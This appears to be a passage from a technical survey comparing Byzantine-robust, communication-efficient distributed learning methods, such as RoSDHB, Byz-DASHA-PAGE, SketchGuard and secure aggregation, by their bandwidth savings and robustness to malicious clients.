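The vote ignores the size of each client's gradient. If six clients have a gradient of 1 and three have a gradient of −10, the average is −2.7 but the vote is positive. Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, also report that sign methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, and that the proof of robustness covers only attackers who decide how to distort their gradients before seeing them.

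An alternative uses error feedback, in which a client stores what compression removed and adds it to the next gradient. If a coordinate is 0.3 every round and that is too small to send, the total grows to 0.6, then 0.9, until it is large enough. The server defends against attackers by discarding the clients with the longest updates. This is simpler than a median, but it misses an attacker who keeps their updates to a normal length.

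The guarantee also allows little compression. When 10% of clients are attackers, the version without error feedback requires the compressed gradient to keep at least 72% of the original's squared length. The version with error feedback has a similar condition. If all coordinates were about equally large, a client would have to send at least 72% of them. In real gradients, a smaller share of the coordinates holds most of the squared length, so sending fewer might be enough. The guarantee also assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

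*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines error feedback with momentum. Each client sends only the largest changes in its momentum. After long training, the error is provably of order $\kappa G^2$, where $\kappa$ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient and $G$ is the fixed part of the differences between honest clients. Training without compression leaves an error of the same order, so compression need not make the final model worse.

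In tests on handwritten characters, 9 of 20 clients were attackers and each client sent a tenth of its coordinates. With nearest-neighbour mixing and a geometric median, accuracy was 71% under the A Little Is Enough attack and about 78% under three other attacks, compared with 80% without attackers. These are good results for so many attackers. But the clients received uniform shares of the data, which probably made their updates similar, and the tests did not include an uncompressed run, so we can't tell how much compression reduced accuracy.

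### Byz-DASHA-PAGE

Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024) reduced the noise differently in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*. In their method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a client compresses the change in its gradient since the last round instead of the gradient itself, with a correction for earlier compression errors. As training settles, the gradient changes less from round to round, so compression adds less noise.

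The previous leading method, Byz-VR-MARINA, also compresses changes but needs an occasional full upload. With $\alpha=10$, each client sends a full gradient in at most a tenth of the rounds, and at exactly a tenth the average upload is 8.7 megabytes instead of 5.25. The proven error from differences between clients is also at least ten times as large as for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

Byz-DASHA-PAGE uses more memory to achieve this. Each client stores four vectors as long as the model, which take up 160 megabytes for a 40-megabyte model. The proof also needs an extra assumption about how differently the honest clients' gradients change as the weights change.

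### RoSDHB step by step

Gupta and colleagues' method, RoSDHB (Robust Sparsified Distributed Heavy-Ball), is simpler. "Heavy-ball" is another name for momentum. In each round:

1. The server sends out the model and a random mask that selects $k$ coordinates.
2. Each client computes its gradient and uploads the $k$ selected values.
3. The server multiplies them by $\alpha$ and fills in zeros for the other coordinates.
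4. It uses the results to update a separate momentum for each client, giving the previous value a weight of $\beta$.
5. It applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the momentums and adjusts the model.

The mask makes the clients' noise vary together, and the momentum smooths it over time. For a constant gradient of 1 and $\alpha=10$, momentum with $\beta=0.8$ lowers the noise's standard deviation from 3 to 1, and $\beta=0.99$ lowers it to 0.2.

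Clients need only half the memory that Byz-DASHA-PAGE requires, because the server keeps the momentums. With 20 clients and the report's example model, the server needs about 1.7 gigabytes to store them. The server also has to identify each client and receive an update from it every round, which suits a fixed group of network operators better than passing cars.

After $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of order

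$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{T}+\kappa G^2\Big),$$

provided that $\kappa B^2\le 1/7$. Here $B$ describes how the differences between honest clients grow with the gradient. The first term in the brackets shrinks as training continues. The second remains, but it doesn't contain $\alpha$, so compression slows training without raising the limit on the final error.

For example, with 20 clients, 2 attackers and $B^2=1$, the lowest possible κ is $2/16=1/8$. This satisfies the condition and makes the factor in front of the brackets $1/(1-1/8)=8/7$, so the second term contributes $G^2/7$. But no known rule reaches that κ. The trimmed mean has a κ of 0.84, so the theorem applies to it only if $B^2$ is below about 0.17.

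The constants left out of this formula are also large. The full theorem gives 31 $G^2$ for the second term instead of $G^2/7$. It also prescribes small steps and momentum that changes so slowly that, at $\alpha=10$, it would average over roughly 19,000 rounds. Gupta and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits lasted 250 rounds and used $\beta=0.8$. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how training time depends on compression, but not for predicting how many rounds a real system needs.

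### Smaller uploads, more rounds

To bring the first term down to a given level, $T$ has to grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Each round uploads $1/\alpha$ as many bytes, so the total upload stays the same. In the worst case, a job that took 100 rounds at 40 megabytes would take 1,000 rounds at 4 megabytes, and the uploads would still come to 80 gigabytes. Clients would also compute ten times as many gradients and download the model ten times as often.

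Byz-DASHA-PAGE can do better when there are many clients and few attackers. On the reading of its bound most favourable to it, which Gupta and colleagues worked out, the number of rounds grows in proportion to

$$1+4(\alpha-1)\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\sqrt\kappa\Big).$$

With 10,000 clients, one attacker and the lowest possible κ, tenfold compression multiplies the number of rounds by only 1.7, and total uploads fall by about three quarters, even with a separate mask for each client. With 20 clients and 2 attackers, the same compression multiplies the number of rounds by 22 and nearly triples the uploads. But the server would need about 800 gigabytes of memory to keep its records on 10,000 clients.

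These are upper bounds, so real training may need far fewer rounds.

### Measured savings

Gupta and colleagues tested RoSDHB against Byz-DASHA-PAGE with ten honest clients, a trimmed mean and mildly uneven data. The attackers used the method from *Fall of Empires*, which tries to reverse the direction of training. On MNIST digits, where clients sent at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB ended above 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE at about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, where clients sent at least a quarter of the coordinates, RoSDHB ended above 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE at about 44%. The CIFAR-10 runs also used small random batches, which the theorem doesn't cover.

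RoSDHB also performed better on very uneven data. With one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates sent, it reached 93.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 71.9% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

The best-looking saving is on MNIST, where RoSDHB uploaded 89% fewer coordinates than Byz-DASHA-PAGE when clients sent 30% of them per round. At that setting, Byz-DASHA-PAGE needed 387,551 coordinates per client to reach 85% accuracy, but it needed only 231,868 without compression, so compressing increased its traffic. Its learning rate may partly explain the increase. Gupta and colleagues used 0.008 for the compressed runs at 30% and below, and they tested no rates between that and 0.04.

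RoSDHB's own uncompressed runs are a better baseline. The table shows what RoSDHB needed to reach 85% accuracy on MNIST with a network of about 12,000 weights.

| Share of coordinates sent | Rounds, 1 attacker | Values uploaded per client, 1 attacker | Rounds, 3 attackers | Values uploaded per client, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6 | 125,398 | 18.2 | 215,306 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 63,882 | 18.4 | 108,836 |
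| 30% | 12.0 | 42,588 | 21.0 | 74,529 |
| 10% | 20.6 | 24,370 | 33.4 | 39,512 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 47,912 | 133.8 | 79,143 |

Sending a tenth of the coordinates cut the total data uploaded by 81% with one attacker and 82% with three. The number of rounds about doubled, whereas the theorem allows for ten times as many. The saving was smaller when less than a tenth was sent, because training slowed faster than the uploads shrank.

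Most of this saving disappears if downloads count equally. With one attacker, the uncompressed run moved about 251,000 values per client in both directions combined. The run at 10% moved slightly more, about 268,000, because it downloaded the full model in twice as many rounds. The run at 30% moved about 185,000, a saving of 26%. Upload figures may still be the better measure for phones, which usually upload more slowly than they download, and for roadside units, which can broadcast the model once to every car. Rammal and colleagues also describe Byz-EF21-BC, which compresses messages in both directions.

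To reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, clients that sent a quarter of the coordinates uploaded 70% fewer values than clients that sent three quarters when there was one attacker, and 57% fewer when there were three. Training ended at a much higher accuracy than 40%, and the comparison does not include an uncompressed run.

Training for several steps between uploads may save more bandwidth than any of the methods above. In Khan and colleagues' MNIST test, it cut uploads to a fortieth and also made the attack less harmful. Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested RoSDHB with several local steps, so it is unknown whether the two savings would multiply.

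### Redundant work instead of larger messages

Compression and robust aggregation conflict partly because honest updates differ, so another approach is to make those updates more alike. Gradient coding does this by having several devices compute gradients on the same data.

Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, divide the training data into $N$ subsets, one for each of $N$ devices, but give every device a copy of all of them. In each round, a device computes gradients on $r$ subsets, averages them and sends one update of the usual length. If $\beta^2$ is the variance between the subsets' gradients (unrelated to the momentum $\beta$), an honest device's update has an expected squared distance from the overall average of at most

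$$\frac{N-r}{r(N-1)}\,\beta^2 .$$

With 100 devices, averaging 10 subsets lowers this to 9% of $\beta^2$, and averaging 20 lowers it to 4%. If every device uses all 100 subsets, the honest updates are identical.

DRACO, an older method, removes the attackers' influence completely, but with 20 attackers among 100 devices, each device had to compute 41 gradients per round. Li and colleagues' method came close to DRACO's training loss with 20 gradients per device. They also tested a version that compresses the updates against 30 attackers, with each device computing 3 gradients and sending 30% of the coordinates. Combined with nearest-neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean, this version did better than the same aggregation rule without redundant computation. With the trimmed mean alone, it did slightly worse than Ghosh and colleagues' norm filter.

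Tripling the work per round would matter on a phone, although Li and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Their only test was linear regression with 100 weights, where computing gradients takes almost no work.

Copying the CIFAR-10 training images to 20 devices takes about 3 gigabytes, or 150 megabytes per device, compared with 80 gigabytes for the updates. The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, since every device sees all the data. Li and colleagues intend the method for spreading computation over many machines, not for federated learning. An operator who is allowed to share the data this way could also keep some of it as trusted data for testing updates.

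### Screening short sketches first

A server that rejects an update has already used bandwidth to receive it. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) describes SketchGuard, a system without a server in which clients send a short summary before exchanging whole models with their neighbours in a network. Each client keeps the models that are close enough to its own.

A sketch is a summary of a model, made by multiplying each weight by +1 or −1 at random and adding the results in groups. For example, the weights (3, 1, −2, 4) could become (5, 3), where 5 is the first weight minus the third and 3 is the fourth minus the second. The distance between two sketches is usually close to the distance between the models. Rangwala and colleagues reduced models of 834,000 weights to 400 numbers.

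But an attacker who knows the groups and signs can add 100 to both the first and third weights without changing the sketch. SketchGuard prevents this as follows:

1. Each client sends its neighbours a hash of its model, a short fingerprint that commits it to that model.
2. A public random seed then sets the groups and signs, and the clients exchange sketches.
3. A client fetches full models only from neighbours whose sketches are close to its own.
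4. It checks each fetched model against its hash and sketch and measures the exact distance. It drops models that are too far away and bans neighbours whose models don't match.

Without these precautions, attackers who knew the seed raised the test error to 98% when they made up 40% of the clients.

With 30% attackers, SketchGuard used 70% of the original bandwidth when the filter rejected the attackers' models. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the filter accepted the poisoned models, so clients fetched them in full and saved no bandwidth. They also saved none when there was no attack, and rounds took 21% longer because of the extra exchanges. As long as most neighbours are honest and pass the filter, the saving can't exceed half.

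The same idea could work with a server. If the server rejected 2 of the 20 clients in the bandwidth estimate, uploads would fall from 80 to 72 gigabytes. Sending 8-bit numbers would reduce uploads to 20 gigabytes even without an attack, and in Rangwala and colleagues' tests this changed the test error by at most 0.3 points. Combining the two methods used 17% of the original bandwidth when 30% of participants were attackers. Neither method helps an unusual honest client that the filter wrongly rejects, because the sketches reproduce the filter's decisions.

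### Partial sharing as a defence

Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026) argue in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* that sending fewer weights can itself protect the model. Their system predicts numbers with error ranges. In each round, a client exchanges a random $M$ of the model's $D$ weights with the server, which averages what it receives.

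If an attacker adds random noise to every weight, only the noise on the selected weights reaches the shared model. This reduces the expected energy of the noise (its squared length) to $M/D$ of its original value, or a tenth if clients share a tenth of the weights. Honest clients also share less per round, which slows training, so the model improves only if the benefit of less noise outweighs the slowdown.

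The analysis covers linear regression with random noise that doesn't depend on which weights the client shares. Lari and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to the selection of weights. Even without knowing the selection, an attacker can cancel the reduction in the attack's effect by making the noise about three times stronger. Partial sharing therefore saves bandwidth and weakens some attacks, but it can't replace a robust aggregation rule.

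### When the server receives only a sum

Over-the-air summation saves far more bandwidth. All clients transmit at the same time on the same frequency, and their radio waves add up on the way to the receiver. Twenty updates take the airtime of one, so the 80 gigabytes of separate uploads would take the airtime of 4 gigabytes. The two transmitters in Sagduyu and colleagues' work share a channel in much the same way.

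The server then receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't compute their median, measure the distances Krum uses, clip a large update or check each update against trusted data. A malicious client can transmit a huge update, and the server can't subtract it from the sum.

*Robust Aggregation in Over-the-Air Computation with Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper, combines over-the-air learning with a median. A semantic autoencoder compresses the model's parameters into short vectors, and the system takes the median of each component. It reached about 96% accuracy on MNIST, 3.3% better than conventional federated learning. The paper reports gains under channel noise and uneven data, not under attack. Computing a median also requires each client's individual values, so clients would have to take turns or use separate channels. That would lose the main bandwidth saving of over-the-air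 summation, although the short vectors would recover part of it.

A compromise is to average clients' updates in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This is Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing, with each group's signals added together over the air. The next table applies it to the 20 clients in the earlier example, with 2 attackers in different groups. The last column estimates the unavoidable squared error as a multiple of the variance between honest clients. It uses the lowest possible κ for that number of groups and assumes that averaging $s$ clients divides the variance by $s$.

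| Arrangement | Airtime over 100 rounds, as separate uploads | Corrupted inputs | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate clients | 80 GB | 2 of 20 | 0.125 |
| 10 groups of 2 | 40 GB | 2 of 10 | 0.17 |
| 5 groups of 4 | 20 GB | 2 of 5 | 0.5 |
| One sum | 4 GB | 1 of 1 | No limit |

Groups of two look like a good tradeoff because they halve the airtime and increase error by a third. With groups of four, as few as three attackers could corrupt most of the averages.

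### Adding secure aggregation

Secure aggregation causes the same conflict by design, because it is meant to hide individual updates. In the usual protocol, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients have the values 3 and 5 and agree on 100, they send 103 and −95. The server learns the sum, 8, but neither value.

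Secure aggregation works with sparsification only if paired clients send the same coordinates, since otherwise some of the random numbers hiding their values don't cancel. Using the same sparsification mask for every client solves this. Low-precision numbers save less bandwidth than usual, because each hidden value needs enough bits to hold the whole sum. Twenty 8-bit values can add up to 5,100, which takes 13 bits, so the estimated upload would be about 16 megabytes instead of 10.

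Grouping works here too, but smaller groups give less privacy. In a group of two, a malicious client that works with the server can subtract its own update from the sum and recover the other client's. Smaller groups don't use more bandwidth, because each client still uploads its own hidden update.

Another option is to split each update into two random-looking halves and send them to two servers, which jointly compute the distances that Krum needs. With 20 clients and 10 million weights, each round takes 1.9 billion multiplications on the split values, and the servers have to exchange extra data to do them. The clients also have to trust the servers not to combine the halves.

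The server can instead test only the combined model, as BaFFLe does. Secure aggregation and over-the-air summation still work unchanged, but the server can't remove a poisoned update on its own and has to discard the whole round. If 1% of a large pool of clients are attackers and the server picks 20 clients at random each round, about 18% of rounds include at least one attacker. Repeating those rounds would raise total traffic from 80 to about 98 gigabytes, even if the test made no mistakes. With 10% attackers, 88% of rounds would fail and the total would be about 660 gigabytes.
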